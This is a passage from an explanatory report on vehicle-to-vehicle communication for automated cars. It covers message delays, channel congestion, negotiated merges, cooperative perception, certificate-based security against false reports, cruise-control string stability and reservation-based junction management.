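SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), or J3186, is the American standard for the fourth row, though its publication doesn't mean that cars use it. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) found carmakers introducing V2X warnings for drivers, especially in China, while cooperative manoeuvres were "still further down the road". The more recent *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* demonstrates an implementation of ETSI's unfinished standard, in which one car announces a planned cut-in and an automated car slows down to make room.

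### One hard stop, from sensor to brakes

Suppose Car A brakes hard on a motorway. Car B, a driverless car travelling at 100 km/h, can't see A because a lorry is between them. A's sensors detect the braking, and its software puts the new brake status and acceleration into its next BSM, with an optional flag for hard braking. In Europe, A could also send a DENM, a separate message for sudden events. B's radio receives the message and checks the signature. B then compares A's position and heading with its own to check whether A is ahead in the same lane, and decides what to do.

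ETSI describes the delay in such an exchange as the sum of the times for sensing, deciding, preparing the message and transmitting it. The table applies this to A and B. Its radio time matches ETSI's "few milliseconds", but the other times are invented.

| Step | Time | Distance B covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A senses and processes its braking | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| A waits for its next scheduled message | Up to 100 ms | 2.8 m |
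| A signs and prepares the message | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
| The message travels by radio | 5 ms | 0.1 m |
| B decodes and checks it | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
| B decides what to do | 55 ms | 1.5 m |
| B's brakes take effect | 200 ms | 5.6 m |
| **Total** | **400 ms** | **11.1 m** |

If B had a human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, it would travel about 42 metres before the driver touched the brake. Waiting 0.1 seconds for the next message would add only 2.8 metres, so ten messages a second is enough for warning human drivers. But when B is driverless, the same wait is a quarter of its total delay. A could shorten the wait by sending an extra message as soon as it brakes hard.

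B doesn't have to brake as hard as A. It could ease off at first and brake harder once its own sensors show the lorry slowing, which would also limit the harm if the message were false. If the lorry weren't there, B's cameras and radar could detect A's braking about as quickly as the radio message could arrive.

### When the road is full

The delay gets longer when many cars share the channel. Suppose that a message takes up 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits, including its signature. The channel carries 6 million bits a second, and cars can use about 60% of that before too many messages clash. With *N* cars in range, each can then send

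0.6 × 6,000,000 / (2,400 × *N*) = 1,500 / *N*

messages a second, up to the normal limit of ten.

| Cars in range | Channel load if each sends ten a second | Messages each car can send per second | Distance covered between messages at 100 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40% | 10 | 2.8 m |
| 200 | 80% | 7.5 | 3.7 m |
| 400 | 160% | 3.75 | 7.4 m |
| 800 | 320% | 1.9 | 14.8 m |

Congestion control works without a central controller because each car measures how busy the channel is and sends less often when the channel is crowded. Without this, 400 cars would try to send more than the channel can carry, and many messages, including urgent ones, would interfere with each other and be lost.

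Sending less often does less harm than the table suggests, because crowded roads are usually slow. With 400 cars in range, a car in a 30 km/h queue covers only 2.2 metres between messages. A traffic jam next to a fast-moving carriageway is a harder case, because hundreds of nearly stationary cars take up airtime that the fast ones need. Letting braking cars send more often than stationary ones would help.

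Planned paths take up more space in a message than a position and a speed. The format in ETSI's study allows up to 16 possible paths in one message, each covering about the next 30 seconds. If 200 cars each sent a 600-byte message of this kind ten times a second, these messages alone would take up 160% of the channel's capacity. At one a second, they would take up 16%. Cars can therefore share their plans routinely only if they send them less often or keep the messages short.

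### Why a warning doesn't settle who goes first

M can learn from a BSM that L is approaching at 100 km/h and will reach the end of the ramp when M does. L can learn the same about M. The messages reveal the conflict but not whether either car will slow down. If both cars drive cautiously, both may slow down, and the next messages, sent ten times a second, will only report that they are slowing.

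A warning meant for human drivers only needs to alert them to something they may have missed, because they then decide what to do using their usual rules and habits. The message can give a driverless car information about what it can't see, but even with a clear view, the cars would still have to work out how to merge.

SAE's emergency vehicle alert warns nearby cars of an ambulance or other emergency vehicle, and can also include advice from a standard list of phrases. If the ambulance in the experiment described earlier could have told both cars which side to pull over to, that would have settled the clash between the American and Indian rules, because nobody disputes the ambulance's priority. M and L have no such third party, so they need either a rule they already share or a way to reach an agreement.

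### Asking for a gap

Cars reach agreement by negotiating explicitly under SAE's J3186, while ETSI's basic idea is that cars publish their plans and change them to fit each other's.

In ETSI's version, M and L each regularly broadcast the path they currently plan to take. If L has priority, M must plan a path that stays out of L's way. M can also send a path it would prefer, in which it enters ahead of L. L checks whether that path conflicts with its own plan and, if so, how much making room would disrupt its driving. If the disruption is small enough, L changes its plan, and M takes the change as acceptance. An extension lets L accept or refuse explicitly.

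Cars can give each path a cost from −1, for the best path they could take with everyone's help, to 1, for the worst they would accept to help someone else. ETSI acknowledges that manufacturers will calculate this cost differently. A cost of 0.3 from a Waymo may not mean the same as 0.3 from a Zoox, so the cars can't settle a dispute just by comparing their numbers.

In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated a more explicit exchange for lane changes, following both SAE's and ETSI's principles. Each car broadcasts its plans at least once a second. A car that needs a gap sends a request every 0.1 seconds, and the negotiation ends if there is no agreement within half a second. If the other car accepts, it sends a response every 0.1 seconds until the first car confirms. Both cars then send updates until the manoeuvre is over or expires,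 after at most eight seconds.

In the simulation, the car making room brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. After five seconds, it is 9 metres (about two car lengths) further back than it would have been. The car that requested the gap changes lanes only when the gap is big enough.

At our merge, a protocol of this kind needs six things.

| Element | At the merge | What can happen without it |
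| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | M announces that it plans to join the main road in about five seconds | L notices the conflict late |
| Request | M asks L to slow down and let it in | L doesn't know whether M wants to go first |
| Acceptance | L agrees and sends its new plan | M has to guess why L is slowing down |
| Refusal | L says no | M keeps waiting when it could ask the next car |
| Expiry | The agreement ends at a stated time | M relies on an old promise, or L holds open a gap that M no longer needs |
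| Default | With no agreement, M gives way | Each car interprets the silence in its own way |

Knowing which car to ask also helps. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues note that neither standard says how to choose a partner, and that most research considers only the car directly behind the gap. When their simulated cars could also ask cars further back, 20–30% of the negotiations they started were with the second car, and the success rate stayed about the same. Asking the third or fourth car made almost no difference.

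### When no answer comes

If L doesn't answer M's request, L may have no radio, may not have received the request, or may have rejected it. M can't distinguish between these cases, so it has to treat all three as a refusal.

Repeating the request makes it more likely that at least one copy arrives. A car that sends it every 0.1 seconds can send about five copies in half a second. If each had a 20% chance of being lost, independently of the others, all five would be lost about once in 3,000 attempts. If congestion control left room for only two, both would be lost 4% of the time. Real losses are often not independent, because a lorry that blocks one message may well block the next.

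A crowded channel can also make a negotiation expire when both cars want to agree. In the earlier example, each car can send one message every 0.27 seconds when 400 cars are in range. If L waits that long to respond and M does the same to confirm, the exchange takes 0.54 seconds, just over the limit. In an earlier study, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues also found that congestion control can significantly affect manoeuvre coordination. Giving negotiations priority on the channel would help, but it would leave less room for other messages.

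Sending more messages can't make an agreement completely certain. Suppose L accepts and M confirms, but the confirmation never arrives. M treats the agreement as settled, while L abandons it when the time runs out. L could acknowledge the confirmation, but then L couldn't detect whether M had received the acknowledgement. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and they have proved that no number of acknowledgements solves it if any message can be lost. M therefore has to check with its own sensors that the gap is there before it moves over, as both ETSI and Molina-Masegosa and colleagues require.

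The cars also need a rule for what to do if the exchange breaks off partway. In *AutoMCM* (2021), a proposed protocol for automated cars, both cars go back to driving independently if they stop receiving each other's status messages. That is sensible as long as each can still drive safely without the other's help. For instance, L might close the gap again, so M must still be able to stop.

ETSI's study leaves two harder problems. The first is that the cars may disagree about whether there is a conflict. In its example, a car joining a motorway accepts coming within one second of a collision with another car, but that car requires more than a second, so the joining car sees no conflict to negotiate. The second problem is ETSI's fallback for conflicts that persist, which is typically for every car involved to slow down, whoever has priority. This is a good way to avoid a crash, but if no law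 settles who goes first, two cars at a double-parked van could both slow down until they are stuck.

Two cars with equal right of way may also try to enter the same gap. When both are moving into the same lane, ETSI gives the gap to the first car to announce its plan. But if both announce at the same moment, or neither receives the other's message, each may treat itself as first. Once they do receive each other's messages, they need another tie-break. For example, the car with the lower temporary ID could go first. Because IDs differ even between cars running identical software, this would work for two cars that would otherwise keep making the same choice. The cars would have to keep their IDs until the manoeuvre was over, which ETSI says needs special handling because the security system changes them from time to time. Both manufacturers would also have to use the same tie-break.

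## Can a car rely on what another car tells it?

A message helps a car most when it describes something the car can't see. Suppose Car B is driving at 50 km/h past a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it, 15 metres ahead. If B takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 20 metres to stop, so it hits her at roughly 29 km/h. Car A, coming the other way, could already see her before she stepped out. If A's message reaches B one second before she comes into B's view, B has 29 metres to stop and does so almost 9 metres short of her.

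Cooperative perception is most useful in a case like this. But the van blocks B's view, so B can't check the message, and a wrong message can do the most harm when B has no way to check it.

### Raw data, features or finished detections

Car A can share what it senses with car B in three forms. It can send raw sensor data, such as lidar points, which B's software processes as if they came from B's own lidar. This loses no information but uses a lot of bandwidth. It can send features, the grids of numbers that a neural network computes partway through processing the sensor data. Or it can send finished detections, such as "pedestrian, at this position, moving at this speed". Researchers call these early, intermediate and late fusion.

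Finished detections are by far the smallest. At 40 bytes each, 50 objects would take up 2 kilobytes. The sensor-sharing messages described in the previous section carry finished detections. But A's software has to decide what is there without B's data. If only a few of A's lidar points hit the pedestrian, A may not report her, even though those points combined with a few of B's might have been enough to detect her.

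### How much sharing improves detection

Researchers measure the benefit on recordings in which every object has a label. The usual score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It rises when the software finds more of the labelled objects and falls when it reports things that aren't there. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled box by enough, often 50%. (The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.)

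Data from other vehicles and roadside sensors can help a car detect objects, but the measured benefit depends heavily on how researchers test it. DAIR-V2X, a dataset from real junctions, pairs one car with one set of roadside sensors. In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) found that adding the roadside view raised the score for detecting cars from 68.5 to 75.6. Published results on V2X-Real, which has several vehicles and several roadside units, show a bigger rise, from 21.2 to 35.8. But Zhao and colleagues first measured a gain of only 1.6 points on V2X-Real, because they had merged vehicles, pedestrians and trucks into one class, left out more distant objects, and used a model trained on only part of the data.

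For the pedestrian behind the van, the score for pedestrians matters more than the average over all objects. Song, Kang and Ahn (2026) report it separately in *HyDRA*. They combined data from up to four vehicles and roadside units in V2X-Real, then repeated the test with random errors in the position (typically 0.4 metres) and heading (typically 0.4 degrees) of each. A detection needs an overlap of at least 30% to count as correct in these scores.

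| Object | One car alone | Sharing | Sharing with position errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 64.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Pedestrians | 32.9 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Trucks | 51.6 | 54.2 | 51.9 |

Sharing helps cars detect pedestrians when the positions are accurate, but even slight position errors make the results much worse than not sharing, although HyDRA is designed to correct such errors. This is mostly because a small box loses more of its overlap than a large one when both shift by the same distance. If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 metres square and A reports it 0.4 metres to one side, the overlap is 20%, which counts as a miss. A car's box shifted sideways by the same distance still overlaps by about 64%.

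The score therefore exaggerates the harm in the van example. A report that places a pedestrian 40 centimetres from her true position is much more useful to B than no report. The errors do more damage when B can already see her, because B may then take A's report to be about a second person.

### Partners with different software

Cars from different companies will run different perception software, and HyDRA's developers are among the few to have tested such a mix on real recordings. In the test above, one partner had trained jointly with the receiving car, while two used different kinds of neural network. *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism* (2025) also tests partners with different networks on DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real.

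More surprisingly, combining features can make detection worse even when the partners have the *same* kind of network. Song and colleagues trained one on the same data as the receiving car's network, but separately. The receiving car scored 38.5 (at the 50% overlap) with no partners, 36.4 when it combined such partners' features directly with its own, and 41.3 when it combined finished detections instead. This resembles the cross-play failures described earlier, since each network had developed its own internal code. But the separately trained network had also learned to work alone, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

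HyDRA's remedy is for B to run A's features through B's own software and compare the result with the detections A sent. B uses the features if the two match and only the detections if they don't. This raised the score to 47.7 without retraining. However, all the partners came from one laboratory and used the same layout for the feature grid, which competing companies would have to standardize first.

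### Late data

The tests so far assume that the data arrives without delay. According to *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), when the roadside data is more than 100 milliseconds old, the gain on DAIR-V2X falls sharply and the car does about as well as it would alone.

Actual radio links are often slower than that. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured the C-V2X links between three cars and a roadside unit as the cars drove through junctions, motorway ramps and parking lots. The table gives scores at 50% overlap for one car with three partners.

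| Method | Data per frame | Time to send it | Score with an unlimited link | Score over the real link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 MB | 10 s | 74 | 52 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

The method that performs best with an unlimited link isn't the best over the real one. Even CoSDH, which selects the most useful parts of the features, takes 0.9 seconds to send a frame, nine times as long as the sensors take to produce one. In that time, a car at 50 km/h moves more than 12 metres and a pedestrian a little over one.

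Wu and colleagues give scores of 18 to 24 for cars alone, so sharing appears to more than double the score even over the real link. That is hard to believe for data that arrives ten seconds late. Parked cars would still be in the same place, but much of the difference probably comes from the detection software. In another of the paper's tests, a different detector on a single car scored 38. The drop from the unlimited to the real link is better evidence, because it compares each method with itself. (CooperScene so far labels only cars, so it can't show what delay does to pedestrian detection.)

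A car also needs a partner nearby. In one part of the V2X-Real dataset, Zhao and colleagues found that the car had no partner within 70 metres in 27% of frames. In another part, it almost always had one. Researchers staged the drives in both parts so that the car would have partners. Zhao and colleagues also cite a measurement on a large road corridor where only about 6% of vehicles were connected.

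### What a valid signature proves

Even a message that arrives on time can mislead B.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does checking the signature catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | A's software mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian | No |
| Forgery by an outsider | Someone on the pavement transmits as a car that doesn't exist | Yes |
| False report by an authenticated car | Someone who controls A makes it leave out the pedestrian | No |
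| Self-serving statement | Car L exaggerates how hard it would be to let Car M in | No |

A sending car signs each message with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which an authority vouches for the matching public key. The receiving car can then verify that an approved device signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. But an approved device can sign false information, so a valid signature doesn't show that the message is true.

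If each car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around a city. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the American solution. Each car gets at least 20 certificates a week, none of which contains its real identity, and switches between them, for example every five minutes. For 300 million vehicles, that comes to about 300 billion certificates a year. Separate organizations run the parts of the system, so at least two would have to collude to track a car. (Privacy is a weaker argument for robotaxis, which are easy to recognize anyway, though their passengers may still care.)

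This way of protecting privacy also lets an attacker who takes over a car with 20 valid certificates pose as 20 cars. Researchers call this a Sybil attack, and it means that B takes a risk if it relies on whatever most of its neighbours report.

Excluding a car that sends false messages is called revocation. In the American design, cars report suspicious messages to an authority, which can add the sender to a list that other cars download. One entry covers all of the sender's certificates. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, explain that in the European design, authorities stop issuing new certificates to the car and let its old ones expire. A car that has been caught can therefore keep sending valid messages until its last certificate expires, which may take weeks. They propose putting a secure chip in each car that deletes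 the car's keys on command, and does so within a guaranteed time even if somebody blocks the command.

All of this depends on deciding correctly whose certificates to revoke. The US Department of Transportation's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* lists that decision among the main challenges, along with the regular internet access that cars need to collect new certificates. Revocation also happens only after a false message has been sent, so it cannot protect whoever receives the first one.

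### Checking a report against other cars

If A's message is false, B's best chance of finding out is a third car that can see behind the van. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks in which one participant invents an object or hides a real one. The attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases. In scenarios based on recordings from a test site, an invented vehicle made Baidu's Apollo driving software stop the car, and hiding a real vehicle during a merge led to a collision.

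The researchers propose a defence in which each car also shares a map that marks the space around it as free, occupied or unknown. If car A reports a vehicle where another car's map shows free space, at least one of them is wrong. In mostly simulated tests, this check caught 91.5% of the attacks, with false alarms in about 3% of cases. It took 92 milliseconds, so it finished before the next lidar frame. The false alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians, because small errors in the maps matter more for small objects.

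The defence works only if at least one honest car can see the spot. That was nearly always true in the simulation, where the honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. But if 20 vehicles are near B and each has a 6% chance of being equipped, there is only a 34% chance that at least two are equipped, one to send the report and one to check it. Even then, the second may not be able to see behind the van.

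Even a 3% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one reported object in 100,000 were fake, the defence would flag about 3,000 genuine objects for each fake one. Many of the false alarms in the study were detections in slightly the wrong place, and most were far from any honest car, so better sensing would remove some of them. But an authority couldn't revoke a car's certificates because of a single alarm.

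Another approach is for B to build up a trust score for each partner over time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, point out a weakness in this. Suppose that B starts with one imaginary correct report and one imaginary false one, then adds up the real ones:

trust = (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

If A reports 100 objects in each of ten frames and lies about the same one every time, A's trust score is 991/1,002, or about 99%. Watching for longer doesn't help, because 99% of A's reports are still true. If B keeps a separate score for each object, A's score for the false one is 1/12, or about 8%.

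Liu and colleagues propose a method called SABER, which keeps separate scores for suspicious objects and uses the lowest one to limit A's overall trust. It looks for errors that persist, because honest mistakes in their data were mostly short-lived and more than 50 metres away. In simulation, it distinguished attackers from honest cars much better than an earlier method that pooled all the reports. But the study doesn't cover an attacker that stays silent about the pedestrian and claims it couldn't see her.

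Distrust can also do harm. In another simulation, Zhao and colleagues found that corrupting one partner's data with random noise lowered the score by only 0.7 points, because the other partners' data made up for it. Two trust filters lowered it by 13 and 21 points when no partner was sending false data, because they discarded useful data. Random noise is a much weaker test than targeted false data, and an average score barely changes if the one object missed is a pedestrian. Still, B could do worse by distrusting every partner than by occasionally using a faulty partner's data.

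Cross-checking also works less well within one fleet. Two Waymos running the same software may both miss the pedestrian for the same reason, and B would count that as agreement.

### When exaggeration pays

Other cars can use their sensors to check a report about a pedestrian, but not to measure how undesirable slowing down would be for L. In ETSI's scheme, each car rates this for itself, so a company whose formula rated every delay as highly undesirable would get its cars through merges faster, without any of them sending a message that is clearly false.

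*Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (2018) models a similar problem on a motorway with restricted lanes. The roadside unit authenticates every message, but a traveller can still misstate the class of their vehicle to get into a faster lane, which slows everyone else in it. The operator has to inspect some vehicles to deter false claims.

Another option is to design the rules so that cars gain nothing by lying. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) does this for a junction where cars request times to cross. *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023) reviews designs that use payments, including one in which each car pays for the delay it causes others.

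Such a payment could work at the merge by having each car report what waiting would cost it. The car that reports the higher cost goes first and pays the amount the other reported. Neither car can do better than telling the truth. Suppose waiting costs M three cents and L five. If both are honest, L goes first and pays three cents to avoid a five-cent delay, so it gains two cents. If M claims six cents instead, it goes first but pays five cents to avoid a three-cent delay. If L claims two cents, it has to wait and loses its two-cent gain.

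*Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) similarly found that cars that misstated the value of their time tended to end up worse off, in a simulated junction with 1,200 vehicles an hour. But payments require every car to have an account, and a fleet could still cheat. If three cars compete and one company owns the two with the highest costs, one of them can understate its cost so that the other pays less.

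A car's announced plans are easier to check than its claims to be in a hurry, because other cars can record whether L did what it announced. A single departure from the plan proves little, since L may have had to brake for a cyclist. But a regulator with thousands of records could see whether one company's cars depart from their announced plans more often than other companies' cars do, or claim to be in a hurry at every merge.

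### Driving safely without messages

Links will fail because of congestion, obstacles, broken radios or deliberate jamming. The American certificate system was designed on the assumption that this would be a nuisance at worst. Brecht and colleagues explain that its risk assessment covered only messages that warn a driver, not messages that control the car. The main danger it identified was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. That conclusion doesn't carry over to a driverless car, which has nobody to judge whether a warning makes sense.

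The safest rule is for B never to enter a situation it can handle only if another message arrives. With 15 metres of clear view past the van, B can stop in time from about 42 km/h. Suppose B passes the van at 50 km/h because A has reported that nobody is behind it. If the link then fails and someone steps out, B would need five more metres to stop. B also can't treat silence as an all-clear, because A's radio might be broken.

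If messages cease, B should slow down to a speed that its own sensors justify and keep driving rather than stop. Jamming would cut off every car in an area at once, so a fleet that responded by stopping would block the streets. If the unconfirmed account of the Wuhan stoppage is right, Baidu's cars responded in roughly this way when they lost their servers.

B can therefore act on a warning from A much more readily than on an all-clear. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is a million times as bad as slowing down needlessly (an invented figure). Slowing down is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above one in a million. Even if nine out of ten warnings were false, a warning would still mean a 10% chance, far above that threshold. For B to speed up, an all-clear would have to bring the chance below one in a million. If someone is about to step out from behind one van in 1,000,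 and A misses 1% of such people, the chance that someone is there despite A's all-clear is about one in 100,000, which is still ten times too high.

This asymmetry loses part of the benefit of communicating. B has to pass the van at 42 km/h instead of 50, even when A correctly reports that the pavement is empty. Messages would still protect a pedestrian who steps out closer than B had allowed for, but they wouldn't make B's trip any faster. A car can recover some of the loss when it has time to check. At a merge, for example, M can start to prepare as soon as L promises a gap, then check the gap with its sensors just before moving over.

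The rule also leaves B open to false warnings. Someone who can't make B speed up may still be able to make it crawl or stop, and a fleet that heeds every warning would be easy to delay. Braking also has risks, since in most of the serious Waymo crashes reviewed earlier, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. So B should usually ease off first, as with the hard stop hidden by a lorry. If its own sensors can't confirm the danger, a second car it has reason to trust may be able to.

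## How can messages help cars follow, merge and cross?

A car that keeps itself safe without messages can still use them to waste less time and road space. The help it needs from messages depends on the manoeuvre. To follow closely, it needs early information about what the car ahead is doing. To cross a junction without stopping, it needs a time slot that no other vehicle will use. To change lanes in heavy traffic, it needs another vehicle to make room.

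### Following without making waves

When a car slows down, the car behind it also slows, usually by slightly more or slightly less. A line of cars is string stable if such a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes back along the line. Suppose the front car's speed swings up and down in a steady rhythm. The gain is the size of the resulting swing in the next car's speed divided by the size of the front car's swing. The line is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, from slow swings to fast ones.

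If the gain is 1.1, each car's swing is 1.1 times as big as that of the car ahead, so the swing is about 2.6 times as big after ten cars (1.1¹⁰) and 6.7 times as big after twenty. A gain of 0.9 would cut it to about a third after ten. Passengers in any one car might not notice the difference between these gains, but in a long line a gain above 1 can turn a touch of the brakes into a traffic jam with no visible cause.

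Adaptive cruise control, a common driver-assistance feature, measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts the speed to maintain it. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers and fitted a simple formula to each:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − η − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

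*T* is the system's target time gap, η is the extra distance it keeps at any speed, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly it corrects errors in gap and speed. The full model also includes a delay of up to a second in measuring the car ahead. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

The formula shows why. Without the measurement delay, the gain at frequency ω satisfies

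gain² = (*k*₁² + *k*₂²ω²) / ((*k*₁ − ω²)² + (*k*₁*T* + *k*₂)²ω²)

This is at most 1 at every frequency only if *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* is at least 2. For the fourteen fitted settings (two for each car), that sum is between about 0.3 and 0.9, and the delay makes stability even harder to achieve. One full-size sedan kept a time gap of about 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting, but with the same *k*₁ and *k*₂ it would have needed about 2.5 seconds. This is also why cars without radios can't keep the same distance at all speeds, since *T* would be zero and so would the sum.

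Gunter and colleagues checked the result on the road with seven of these sedans following a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed to 44 mph, and each car behind it slowed by more than the one in front. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, and its driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so it may underestimate the instability.

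An unstable system can amplify some disturbances and damp others. In the fitted model, the sedan amplifies a swing that lasts 35 seconds to about 1.28 times its size, but shrinks one that lasts six seconds to about 0.33 times its size. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from an earlier test of a 2015 electric car. The car was string unstable, but moderately long lines of it could still damp some disturbances.

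Gunter and colleagues also caution that these systems may still do better than human drivers, whom the study didn't test. It is unclear how today's robotaxis would do in the same experiment.

### What an acceleration signal adds

Ordinary cruise control can't respond until the gap or the speed difference has changed enough to measure. A radio message can report the acceleration behind that change sooner, and the basic safety message already contains it. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the following car adds the reported acceleration to its own formula:

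acceleration = acceleration of car ahead + the same two corrections

The top of the gain fraction then becomes (*k*₁ − ω²)² + *k*₂²ω², which is never larger than the bottom. If the message arrived instantly and the car responded at once, the line would be string stable however short the time gap. In practice, the message takes time to arrive and the engine and brakes take time to respond, so cars still need some gap.

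Gunter and colleagues cite road tests in which connected cruise control achieved string stability, including some with human-driven vehicles in the line. They say Milanés and Shladover showed how to design such a system. No commercially available car had one in 2019.

Vehicles that follow each other closely in this way form a platoon. Platooning is especially attractive for lorries, because driving close together also reduces air resistance. However, a lorry with weaker brakes than the one in front still needs a gap, even if a message removes its reaction delay. Suppose two lorries are travelling at 80 km/h, and the front one can brake at 6 m/s² but the rear one only at 5 m/s². In an emergency stop, the rear lorry travels about 8 metres further, so it needs at least that gap even if the warning is instant. If it relies on its own sensors and takes 0.3 seconds to react, it needs about 15 metres.

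A platoon with 10-metre gaps would therefore be safe only while the messages kept arriving. Under the previous section's rule, a lorry should never depend on the next message for its safety, so it would keep a 15-metre gap and use the radio only to drive more smoothly. That would still help to stop small disturbances from growing, but it would save less road space and fuel than platooning is supposed to.

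### Booking a way across a junction

In Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, a computer at each junction takes bookings from approaching cars. This "intersection manager" can replace the traffic light, and no car may enter without a reservation. A booking has four steps:

1. **Request.** The car sends its expected time and speed of arrival, which way it wants to go, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
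2. **Simulated path.** The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and works out which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. **Conflict check.** The manager compares those tiles with existing reservations. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates as it crosses and, if that conflicts with another booking, a path at constant speed.
4. **Answer.** If one of the paths is free, the manager reserves its tiles and tells the car how to accelerate and which lane to leave by. Otherwise it refuses.

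A car whose request to cross is refused slows down and sends another. A car that can't arrive at its reserved time cancels the reservation, and a car that has crossed sends a message confirming it.

Suppose the tiles are 4 metres wide and cars are 5 metres long and travel at 54 km/h. Each car then occupies a tile for 0.6 seconds. Car P has booked the tile where its path crosses Car Q's, from 5.0 to 5.6 seconds from now. Q is 78 metres from that tile and would occupy it from 5.2 to 5.8 seconds from now, so the manager refuses its request. If Q asks to arrive half a second later, the manager can accept, and Q only has to average 49 km/h until then. By comparison, at a traffic light that is red for half of every minute, a car arriving at a random moment waits 7.5 seconds on average, even if there are no other cars.

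Lost messages cause delays but not collisions. If the manager's confirmation never arrives, the manager has reserved a slot for Q, but Q has no record of it. This is the two generals' problem again, but here the mismatch only leaves some tiles empty for a moment. When Q sends another request, the manager has to clear the unused reservation. In the version of the protocol in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), a new request from a car automatically removes that car's earlier reservation.

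Sensible rules combined badly in Dresner and Stone's first versions, which required cars to cross at a constant speed. A car that had slowed down while waiting for a slot had to cross slowly, which delayed other cars and made them slow down too, until the junction clogged up. The revised manager lets cars accelerate as they cross and rejects constant-speed bookings below 10 m/s.

In another case, the car at the front of a queue couldn't book a slot because cars behind it had already booked conflicting ones. Those cars couldn't use their slots either, because the front car was in their way. To prevent this, the manager now estimates how far away each car is by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After refusing a car, it also refuses cars further back in the same lane until the lane gets a booking.

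### Reservations against traffic lights

In Dresner and Stone's simulations, reservations drastically reduced delays compared with traffic lights when all the cars were driverless and traffic was balanced, according to *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024). Fajardo, Au and colleagues also found much shorter delays than with conventional traffic lights, in a simulation that modelled each car individually.

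Reservations can also be worse than lights. The manager normally serves requests in the order they arrive, which is inefficient if it has to keep switching between roads. Suppose that each switch wastes one second, and that ten cars from one road and ten from another arrive alternately. Serving them in order wastes 19 seconds, while a light that lets each road's ten cars through together wastes only one. In some theoretical examples, such as a junction between a crowded main road and a local street, replacing signals with first-come, first-served reservations increases delays, and in one of them the queue grows without limit.

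The larger practical problem is human drivers. *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) acknowledges that the original system depends on every vehicle having the right equipment. A human driver's car without a radio doesn't send a request, so the manager has no record of it. Roadside sensors could detect the car, but if its arrival time were uncertain by two seconds either way, the manager would have to keep a tile free for 4.6 seconds instead of 0.6. If the driver might turn, the manager would have to keep tiles free along several paths.

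Dresner and Stone propose keeping traffic lights for people and letting equipped cars book a path through a red light when the tiles are free. But Sharon and Stone report that such systems improve little or not at all on ordinary signals when fewer than 90% of vehicles are autonomous. Even at 90%, if the cars near a busy junction are a random mix, the chance that ten of them are all autonomous is only 35%.

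Sharon and Stone propose a hybrid system for the transition. It uses sensors to detect approaching vehicles, so the manager doesn't have to assume that a human driver might be coming along every lane with a green light. In their experiments, it reduced delays for autonomous vehicles even when they made up only 1% of traffic. This gives the first owners of equipped cars a reason to want the system, although traffic as a whole may not have moved noticeably faster.

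### Making room for a lane change

A car stuck behind an obstacle needs room in a lane that other cars already occupy. *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (Hyldmar, He and Prorok, 2019) describes a University of Cambridge study of this problem, using 16 cars at 1:24 scale on a two-lane, U-shaped track. Twenty seconds into each 200-second run, the researchers stopped one car so that it blocked its lane.

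In the runs without cooperation, each car set its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model described earlier. It changed lanes if this would speed up traffic enough and wouldn't make the car behind it in the new lane brake too hard. Up to five cars queued behind the stopped car.

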